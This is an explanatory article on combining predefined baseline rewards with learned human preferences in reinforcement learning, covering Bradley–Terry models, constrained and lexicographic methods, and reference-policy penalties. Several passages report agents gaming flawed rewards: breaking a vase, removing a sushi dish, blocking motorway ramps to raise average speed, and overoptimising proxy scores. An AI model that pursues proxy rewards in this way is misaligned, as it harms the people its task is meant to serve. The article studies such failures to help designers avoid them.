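# Baseline objectives in reinforcement learning and the decision to ask humans for their preferences

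## Task rewards, human preferences and the price of a question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers normally define the reward in advance. For a delivery robot, they might award points for reaching the destination and subtract points for collisions. This reward covers the task but omits much of what the people around the robot care about, such as how close it comes to them or whether it passes between people who are talking. One remedy is to keep the predefined reward and ask people about their other preferences. Answering questions takes time and attention, so the agent also needs a way to judge whether an answer would be useful enough to justify asking.

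### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a robot in a hall, the state might be its position and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, and an action might be a quarter-second of movement.

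A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. Following a policy through one episode produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is its discounted total reward over H steps:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.90 ten steps ahead and about 0.61 fifty steps ahead, so discounting by itself favours quick routes. Because people in a hall move unpredictably, the same policy will earn different returns on different days. The agent therefore looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents as a case of the general principle of maximising expected utility. All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the reward function.

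### What a baseline objective covers

A baseline objective is a reward or goal that designers specify before they collect any human preferences. The term comes from *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning* by Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), who trained a policy for a robot moving among people. They used the baseline objective to narrow the range of policies and reserved human attention for the points where it mattered most. Marta's thesis, *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025), observes that most robot tasks have a predefined goal of this kind, such as reaching a waypoint, and argues that a single reward function cannot capture most human goals.

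*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), for example, uses a "base reward" that gives a robot +1 for reaching its goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle. Two further terms with small weights encourage progress and discourage sharp turning. There is also a penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of a person. At a distance of d metres, it equals (0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2 for each quarter-second step. A robot that stays 0.1 metres from somebody loses 0.0125 per step, or 0.05 per second, so it would take twenty seconds to cancel the reward for arriving (ignoring discounting). The penalty is zero beyond 0.2 metres, so a robot that passes everyone at 0.25 metres does as well on this term as one that stays two metres away, even though many people would mind the difference.

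Designers can choose how much of the reward to fix in advance and how much to leave to users' preferences. In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024), the core reward covers only reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, which the robot must do whatever the user prefers. Keeping a distance from people is one of three adjustable aims, and the robot is penalised under it for coming within two metres of someone. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot whose users can change its priorities while it works by telling it in ordinary language what to do differently.

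These objectives are so regularly incomplete because the designer has to specify more than the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits a reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should behave in its surroundings regardless of the task. The task part is fairly easy to write, because the designer built the agent for that task and has thought about it. The other part has to cover everything else that could happen. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. Going round the vase would take slightly longer, and the reward has a term for time but none for vases, so the agent breaks the vase. A designer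 could add a term for vases, but the list of such terms has no natural end.

Rewards that depend on people's preferences also pose a problem that more careful drafting would not solve. Passers-by differ in how much they mind a robot half a metre away, and a designer who has never met them cannot know what number to put in the reward. The practical way to get that information is from the passers-by themselves.

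### Other meanings of "baseline"

The word has three more established uses in the same literature, and it is easy to trip over them.

In policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, a baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from returns to make learning less noisy. These methods make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. If every action in some state leads to a return near 100, the algorithm pushes all of them up, which obscures the small differences between them. Subtracting a baseline b(s), typically an estimate of the average return from state s, turns returns of 101 and 99 into +1 and −1. Because b(s) is the same for every action and the action probabilities sum to one, its effects cancel on average. The subtraction therefore changes the variance of the estimated gradient but not its expected value (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to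 Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). This kind of baseline doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve, unlike a baseline objective, which defines it.

In experimental reports, a baseline is another method that researchers run for comparison with their own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the word this way in the phrase "the baseline of RL training using the real reward". "Comparison method" is less ambiguous.

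In work on side effects, a baseline is a reference state. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each step, the reward

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state has departed from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline state may be the one in which the agent started, the one that would have come about had the agent done nothing all along, or the one that would have come about had it done nothing at the last step only. The choice has consequences. In a toy sushi restaurant, an agent that took the starting state as its reference removed a dish from the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it, since eating is irreversible. Doing nothing can be a poor reference too: Lindner and colleagues point to a car on a motorway, where inaction probably means a crash. In the formula above, the baseline objective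 is r and the baseline state is s′, so both senses can turn up in one line of algebra.

### Preference queries and the Bradley–Terry model

In a preference query, a person says which of two behaviours or actions they prefer. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people watched two clips of an agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and could choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

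To learn anything from an answer, the agent needs a response model: the probability of each answer, given what the person wants. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R is the return that the person's own preferences would assign to a trajectory, the probability that they prefer trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)}$$

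Equal returns give a probability of one half. A lead of one unit gives 0.73, a lead of two gives 0.88, and a lead of five gives more than 0.99. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

The formula uses only the difference between the two returns. Adding the same constant to every return changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot reveal which return a person would count as zero. Scale does matter, because doubling every return makes the modelled person choose the higher return more consistently. Choosing the units of reward therefore involves a hidden assumption about how reliable people are. The model also predicts almost no mistakes when one option is far better, but real people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person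 answers at random, which keeps the probability of either answer between 0.05 and 0.95.

### Learning from answers

An agent that is unsure what a person wants can hold several hypotheses at once, each with a probability. Bayes' rule shows how an answer should shift those probabilities. For a hypothesis θ about the person's preferences,

$$P(\theta\mid\text{answer})=\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\text{answer}\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

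The probabilities after the update are the posterior, and they become the starting point for the next answer. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the user values clip 1 two units more than clip 2, and under the second, the user values it one unit less. The Bradley–Terry model gives the answer "clip 1" a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. If the user picks clip 1, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. If the model assumes that the user answers at random 10% of the time, it rises only to 0.74, because a less reliable answer is weaker evidence.

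A second identical answer would raise the posterior from 0.77 to 0.91 if the person's errors are independent, which is a strong assumption when the agent has merely repeated its question. The calculation also assumes that the person has a stable preference, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives reasons for caution about this. Preferences drift with experience, sometimes while a person labels one long batch of examples. The way an interface displays the options affects which one people choose. A model that returns a single number also combines considerations that people may keep separate. An agent can therefore reach a very confident posterior using a poor response model.

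### Learning a whole reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that comparisons alone could train agents on fairly complex tasks. Their method runs three processes side by side. The agent acts in its environment and adjusts its policy to maximise the reward predicted by a neural network, the reward predictor. The system sends pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour to a person for comparison. It also adjusts the reward predictor's parameters so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the answers collected so far.

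These experiments had no baseline objective. The researchers even removed the rule that ends an episode when a simulated robot falls over, since the agent could have inferred something about the task from it. With 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, the results were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 queries to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, a task for which nobody had a reward function. They had to keep asking questions throughout training. When they asked only at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

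This method produces a best-fitting reward but no true posterior. The researchers note that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had used Bayesian inference for a similar problem in 2012, with simulated answers. As a rough substitute, the researchers trained three predictors on different samples of the answers. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. They wrote that they would ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, meaning how much an answer should improve the agent's decisions, but left that to future work.

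An answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing. That is cheap, but it assumes a contractor who has agreed to compare clips. Asking has other drawbacks when a robot stops a stranger in a corridor. Marta warns that requests for feedback are a burden and can spoil the interaction they are meant to improve.

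### A robot in a busy hall

In an invented example, a robot has to cross a busy hall with a user walking beside it, and it can choose from four policies. The baseline objective, which covers speed and collisions, gives each policy a return, and the user's preferences raise or lower that return. An easy-going user's preferences change nothing, while those of a wary user who dislikes crowds subtract 8 from the return for the route through the middle and 5 from the return for the route along the edge.

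| Route | Baseline return | Easy-going user adds | Wary user adds | Total, easy-going | Total, wary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: through the crowd | 10 | 0 | −8 | 10 | 2 |
| B: along its edge | 9 | 0 | −5 | 9 | 4 |
| C: detour | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| D: wait | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The robot cannot tell whether its user is easy-going or wary, and gives each a probability of 0.5. On the baseline objective alone, it would take route A. That route is best for an easy-going user, but for a wary user, who would want the detour, it is no better than standing still. The robot could pick a route now, or it could ask first and lose some time and goodwill. What is the most return it should give up for the answer?

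## Ways a baseline objective can restrict the policies considered

How much the robot in the hall should give up for an answer depends on which routes it may take. If the baseline objective rules out the detour, learning that the user is wary can at best move the robot from route A to route B. A designer can give the baseline objective this influence by setting a minimum baseline return, combining baseline and preference returns in a weighted sum, or ranking the baseline above the preferences. A looser method is to train the agent first on the baseline and then on the preferences.

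### A minimum baseline return

Let J_B(π) be the expected baseline return of policy π, and J_P(π) the return that the user's preferences add or subtract. The designer chooses a minimum b, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi J_P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_B(\pi)\ge b$$

A Markov decision process with a limit of this kind is called a constrained Markov decision process. The slack is the gap between b and the best achievable baseline return. In the hall the best baseline return is 10, so a slack of 2 allows routes A, B and C, and a slack of 1 allows only A and B. Reducing the slack from 2 to 1 moves a wary user from the detour to the edge of the crowd and lowers that user's total from 8 to 4. An easy-going user's preferences add zero to every route, so the allowed routes tie and the designer has to add a tie-break, most naturally the baseline return.

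With four routes, the robot can simply strike out those below the minimum. With millions of possible policies it needs another method, and the usual one puts a price λ on each unit of shortfall. This price is a Lagrange multiplier, and it turns the problem into

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi\; J_P(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(J_B(\pi)-b\big)$$

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the present λ, and then it adjusts λ with a step size η:

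$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(b-J_B(\pi))\big)$$

The algorithm raises λ when the chosen route falls short of the minimum and lowers it when the route exceeds the minimum. Suppose the user is wary, the minimum is 9, η is 1 and λ starts at 0.5. Route C scores best, at 0 + 0.5 × (8 − 9) = −0.5, but it falls short by 1, so λ rises to 1.5, then 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. At 4.5, route A scores −8 + 4.5 = −3.5, against −4.5 for C and −5 for B. Route A exceeds the minimum by 1, so λ drops back to 3.5 and C scores best again. From then on the algorithm alternates between A and C and never picks B, even though B is the best single route that meets the minimum.

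### Weighted sums and random mixtures

For any fixed λ, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the two returns, and no choice of weights makes B the best route. If the baseline return has weight w and the preference return has weight 1 − w, B beats A only when w is below 0.75 and beats C only when w is above 0.83. Route A is best when w is above 0.8, and C is best when w is below 0.8.

Choosing B can still be reasonable. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. For the wary user, A at (10, −8), B at (9, −5) and C at (8, 0) are all Pareto-optimal. Route D, at (2, 0), is not, because C has a higher baseline return and the same preference return. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine owner with three possible sites. Two sites yield one mineral each, and the third yields some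 of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies every client, even if no pair of mineral prices would make it the most valuable.

The survey defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best policy for every possible weighting. For the wary user, A and C form such a set, so an agent that stores only this set discards B. A weighted sum also doesn't guarantee a minimum baseline return. If a user valued waiting at +7, equal weights would select D, whose baseline return is only 2.

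B is no longer the best choice if the robot may choose between policies at random. An even mixture of A and C has an expected baseline return of (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 and an expected preference return of (−8 + 0) / 2 = −4. This matches B's baseline return, improves on its preference return of −5, and still meets the minimum on average. The multiplier's endless switching between A and C approximates this mixture.

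The survey proves a general version of this. Mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set can match or beat every other policy, so an agent that may randomise never needs a policy like B. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves the matching result for multipliers, which is that the multiplier problem and the constrained problem have the same best value over a sufficiently general class of policies. In the hall, both values are −4 if the robot may randomise. If it may not, the multiplier problem still gives −4 but the best permitted route gives −5, and the difference of 1 is the duality gap. A worked example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can also appear when the policy has to cope with uncertain transition probabilities, as it must when a robot's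 designers can only guess how a crowd will move.

A policy may need very little randomness. For problems with long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a policy can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring Pareto-optimal policies by randomising in at most one state. The robot, for example, might randomise only at the entrance to the hall.

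Whether mixing is acceptable depends on what the minimum is for. Half the crossings in the mixture earn a baseline return of 8, and the other half take a wary user straight through the crowd. This is fine if the minimum applies to average delivery times over a month, but not if every crossing must meet it. The 2014 survey makes a similar point about medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate. Taking A and C on alternate days would remove the randomness, but the crossings would be just as uneven.

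A designer who wants B itself can replace the adjustable price with a fixed penalty that applies only below the minimum. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a penalty of this shape for language models. In the hall, the robot would maximise

$$J_P(\pi)-\nu\,\max\big(0,\;9-J_B(\pi)\big)$$

B is the best single route whenever ν is above 5, since B scores −5, A scores −8 and C scores −ν. A's extra baseline return gains the robot nothing because the penalty stops once the baseline return reaches 9.

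### Ranking the baseline above the preferences

A lexicographic ordering ranks objectives as a dictionary ranks letters: the second one matters only when the first is tied. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to modern algorithms, proved that these converge, and allowed some slack δ in the definition of a tie. With the baseline ranked first, the surviving policies are

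$$\Pi_1=\Big\{\pi:\;\max_{\pi'}J_B(\pi')-J_B(\pi)\le\delta\Big\}$$

and the agent picks the one with the highest preference return. With no slack, only A survives in the hall, and the user's preferences make no difference at all.

A slack of 2 has the same effect in the hall as a minimum of 8, but the designer needs to know less in advance. Suppose the hall becomes so crowded that the best achievable baseline return is 7. No policy then meets a minimum of 8, and the multiplier grows without bound. A slack of 2 would still admit any policy with a baseline return of at least 5. Skalse and colleagues recommend the ordering when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be. However, a return of 5 may not be good enough, and the designer would get no warning of that from the ordering.

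One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms applies the slack at every step. It estimates the future return of each action under each objective, keeps the actions whose baseline estimate is within a tolerance τ of the best, and chooses among those by preference. The losses at each step can add up to a long-run loss of baseline return as large as τ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a designer who wants to lose no more than 2 in total must set τ to 0.02 or less. Another of their algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first objective, records the level reached, and then improves the second while using multipliers to keep the first near that level.

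The recorded level depends on how well the robot was trained. If the robot never discovers route A and treats 9 as the best achievable return, a slack of 2 admits returns down to 7, which is 3 below the true best. In one of the experiments, a simulated car had to cross a busy junction, and avoiding collisions ranked above arriving. Every algorithm tested had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but still learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but for a designer who ranked collisions first for safety, the ranking had ruled out almost nothing. The opposite problem arose in a gridworld with unsafe squares, where the safest of their agents earned no reward.

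### Training on the baseline first

An agent can also train on the baseline objective until it is competent and then on people's preferences, which is the order Marta and colleagues follow. People then compare clips of a robot that can already cross the hall. The first stage determines where the search begins, but it doesn't prevent the second stage from undoing what the agent has learned.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) began with a driving model trained on recorded driving, which scored 0.651 out of 1 on the real scenes of a difficult driving benchmark. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on an equally weighted sum of safety and progress terms, which lowered the score to 0.445 or 0.490, depending on how the algorithm combined the terms. In the worse of these runs, progress along the route rose from 0.836 to 0.968,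 but the rate of staying on drivable ground fell from 79% to 63%.

### Staying near a reference policy

Language-model training usually guards against this kind of drift with a penalty for moving away from an existing model, the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two policies spread their probability. For a prompt x and a response y, the model maximises

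$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), but a response the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero.

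Staying near a reference policy is different from meeting an objective. If the robot's reference policy is to wait, staying close to it will keep the baseline return close to 2. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states more generally that the guarantees of a constraint "depend on the quantity actually controlled".

In an example from Li and colleagues, a model has two possible responses, which earn rewards of 1 and 0, and a safety rule limits the probability of the first to 30%. The reference policy gives the first response exactly 30% of the time. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of that response by e^20, or about 485 million, so the penalised model gives it almost every time. Even with β = 1, its probability would be 54%. An explicit constraint with a multiplier of 1 cancels the first response's reward advantage and keeps its probability at 30%.

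The same formula shows when training in stages is harmless. If the first stage multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(R_B/β), and the second stage multiplies the result by exp(R_P/β), the exponents add, and joint training on R_B + R_P would produce the same final policy. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) builds a training method on this equivalence. The equivalence holds only if the second stage penalises distance from the first-stage policy and both stages reach their optimum. Even then, the result is the same as training on a weighted sum of the two rewards, which sets no minimum for either.

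A KL penalty on individual actions can also stay small while slight differences in those actions add up to large effects over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated controller that gives insulin to diabetes patients. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. therefore penalise differences in the policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action.

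Their argument starts from a proxy reward, a specified reward that stands in for the true objective. It assumes that the proxy R̃ and the true reward R have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\rm ref},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\rm ref},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\rm ref})}\right)$$

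where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² grows much faster than KL when a policy does things that the reference policy rarely does. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy return by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true return must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the true return may have fallen. The bound applies to any policy, including one from training that stopped early, provided that it does nothing the reference policy would never do. A designer still has to estimate r and χ² to use it.

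Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings with flawed proxies. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. An agent trained on speed alone blocked the motorway's entry ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

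| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

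Each penalty prevented the collapse seen in unpenalised training. The occupancy penalty helped more in glucose control, where the action penalty failed to improve on the reference policy. In the pandemic simulation, even the occupancy penalty missed most of the possible improvement. The occupancy penalty's advantage also depends on which version is used. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, well below the −1.29 of a χ² penalty on actions.

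These figures somewhat overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because they are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer normally cannot observe the true reward. For a language model that gives a single response, the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, so the language-model column compares only χ² with KL. The action and occupancy penalties differ when a model acts over many turns or uses tools.

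### Constraints in practice

Many guarantees for multipliers apply to the average of all the policies that training passes through, whereas people normally use the last one. In the hall, the average is the mixture at (9, −4), but the last policy is either A, which is bad for the wary user, or C, which misses the minimum. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical.

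Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this limit in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, an early study of constrained language-model training. They trained GPT-2, a small model even then, to continue everyday conversations. They used two automatic scores as rewards. One measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures. Training on either score alone first improved this average and then made it worse. They took the scores at which the average began to fall as thresholds, and required the model to reach them while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2.

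This did better than a weighted sum with weights tuned using the same number of preliminary runs. Requiring the scores to equal the thresholds worked slightly better by the end than requiring them to be at least that high, because the looser rule let the intent score keep rising past its useful range. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A minimum is therefore a poor restriction when the baseline reward is misleading at high values. Finding the turning points also required the quality measure that the rewards were meant to replace.

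Li and colleagues address the problem of the last policy. They show that in a simple two-player version of the multiplier problem, standard updates circle the solution and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1 and a coupling strength of 1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or roughly 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Their optimistic update replaces the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which extrapolates to the next gradient and damps the circling. They prove that the last policy then converges to the optimum if the algorithm can adjust every probability freely, and to somewhere near it if the policy is a neural network. In tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, optimistic updates scored better on helpfulness and safety than standard updates. However, the researchers deliberately chose step sizes that make standard updates unstable, and they graded the responses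 with the same learned reward and safety models they had used in training.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the model's training unchanged. With fixed reward and cost models, the KL formula reduces the search for a constrained policy to a search for one number, the multiplier. The guarantee limits only the expected cost according to the cost model, so it does not cover any harm that the cost model misses.

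The strongest recent results for constrained training come from Girgis and colleagues, who adapted multipliers to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training large models. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and scores each one relative to the group, dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the algorithm adds up the reward and the penalties before this division, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of every other term. They therefore standardised each term separately and applied the multipliers afterwards. On the driving benchmark, this raised the score on real scenes from 0.651 to 0.774, compared with 0.737 for an older multiplier method. On synthetic scenes that required the car to correct its course, the older method scored slightly higher (0.536 against 0.516). Giving zero reward for any serious violation scored only 0.612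 on the real scenes, because a single violation prevented the agent from learning anything from the rest of the drive.

They also trained models to solve school mathematics problems in as few words as possible, with correctness as one of the constraints. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with a multi-objective comparison method without constraints averaged 127 tokens (words or pieces of words) per solution but got only 77% of the answers right. The constrained model averaged 257 tokens and got 89% right.

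Even so, the constrained driving model missed its 99% targets for avoiding collisions that were the car's fault, staying on drivable ground and driving in the right direction. It reached 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9% on the real test scenes, and 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7% on the synthetic ones. Writing a minimum into the training objective does not ensure that the finished policy meets it, so a designer who depends on the minimum has to measure the policy's baseline return. For the robot in the hall, if returns vary between crossings with a standard deviation of 3, the average over 100 test crossings has a standard error of 0.3. A measured average of 9.3 would be weak evidence that the true value is above 9.

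## Combining a baseline reward with learned preferences

All the methods in the previous section assume that the designer can already calculate the preference return J_P, but a robot that has just met its user can't. It has to learn what the user likes, and it also needs a weight for those preferences against speed and collisions. In the hall, this weight can be a single number k that multiplies the wary user's figures for J_P, with k = 0 for an easy-going user and k = 1 for a wary one. This is the earlier weighted sum with the weight on the baseline return fixed at 1, and the best route changes from A to the detour when k passes 0.25. Even if the robot learned J_P perfectly, it couldn't choose a route without some idea of k.

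### Comparisons from a robot that can already do the task

Marta and colleagues train an optimal policy for the baseline objective, ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, and fit an estimator of the preference reward to the answers. They then use the estimator to train Pareto-optimal policies that include the behaviour people preferred. The answers for their social navigation policy came from real people in a user study.

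Training on the baseline first should reduce the number of questions people have to answer. An untrained robot bumps into things, so people who compare clips of it mostly report that they dislike collisions, which the baseline objective already covers. In the hall, asking a user to compare the detour with waiting would be just as wasteful, because both kinds of user prefer the detour by six units. Marta's thesis describes two other ways to ask fewer questions. One combines unsupervised learning with uncertainty estimates to pick informative queries, and the other takes a reward function that people have already trained and adapts it to a similar task.

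A policy of this kind is Pareto-optimal for the estimated preferences, which may differ from the real ones. There are also usually many Pareto-optimal policies, so somebody has to choose among them.

De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, made that choice with a fixed weight. They trained four policies on a core navigation reward, with an extra term that pushed the policies to behave differently from one another. They then paired trajectories with the same start and goal, and threw out any that collided or crossed their own path. Thirty-one people each judged 25 pairs three times: in virtual reality, on video from above (the view Marta and colleagues had used), and on video from the position of a bystander. This produced 2,325 answers. The researchers fitted one preference reward r̂ per interface and trained a policy on each, using

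$$r=0.2\,\hat r+0.8\,r_{\text{core}}$$

The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated trips per policy.

| Measure | Virtual reality | Video from above | First-person video | Core reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |

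Adding preferences did not clearly harm performance on the baseline objective. With 1,000 trips, each collision rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the differences between them could easily be chance. The gains from adding preferences were also small. The virtual-reality policy kept 8 centimetres further from the person than the policy trained on the core reward alone, and the policy based on video from above passed slightly closer than that.

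A reward's influence depends on its scale and how often the agent receives it, as well as on its weight, so a weight of 0.2 does not necessarily give preferences a fifth of the influence. The learned reward ranges from −1 to +1 at every step, whereas the core reward reaches its extremes of −10 and +20 only on rare events. Over a trip of 50 steps, the weighted preference term can add or subtract up to 10, and the largest single core reward contributes 16 after weighting. De Heuvel and colleagues chose 0.2 by trial and error, looking for stable training, and did not derive it from people's answers.

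When the same person judged the same pair in two interfaces, their choices matched 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Nobody judged a pair twice in the same interface, so the results don't show how much of the disagreement came from the display and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

### The objection to hand-tuned weights

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) argue in *Residual Reward Models* against keeping the baseline as a separate, competing objective, because designers then have to tune the weights by hand. They instead treat the baseline as a first guess at the true reward and learn a correction to it. This removes the weights, but the scale of the correction relative to the first guess still matters. They standardise the first guess and keep the correction between −1 and +1, which also limits how far people's answers can override the designer.

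The practice they criticise is still in use. At each step, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies a learned human reward by a parameter that controls the strength of the preferences, then adds the result to the environment's reward. In the hall, fixing such a parameter at 0.5 would send every user on the detour, including the easy-going ones.

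### MORAL: learning the weights from answers

*MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), an earlier system by Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), showed that an agent can learn the weights from people's answers. It uses demonstrations to learn what people value and comparisons to learn how much each value should count.

The method starts with demonstrations from one or more experts. For each expert, it runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains an imitator alongside a network that tries to tell the imitator's behaviour from the expert's. That network yields a reward function f_i, which is high for behaviour typical of the expert. The designer can add a hand-written primary reward r_P, which is a baseline objective. The agent's reward is then a weighted sum:

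$$r_w(s,a)=w_P\,r_P(s,a)+\sum_i w_i f_i(s,a)$$

The agent keeps a posterior over the weights. At the start, every set of non-negative weights whose vector has length at most 1 is equally likely. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It trains for a while on the reward given by the average weights under the posterior.
2. During this training, it samples pairs of its own trajectories and keeps the pair for which even the less informative answer would rule out the most weightings (a criterion called volume removal).
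3. It asks a person which trajectory of that pair they prefer.
4. It updates the posterior with Bayes' rule and recalculates the average weights.

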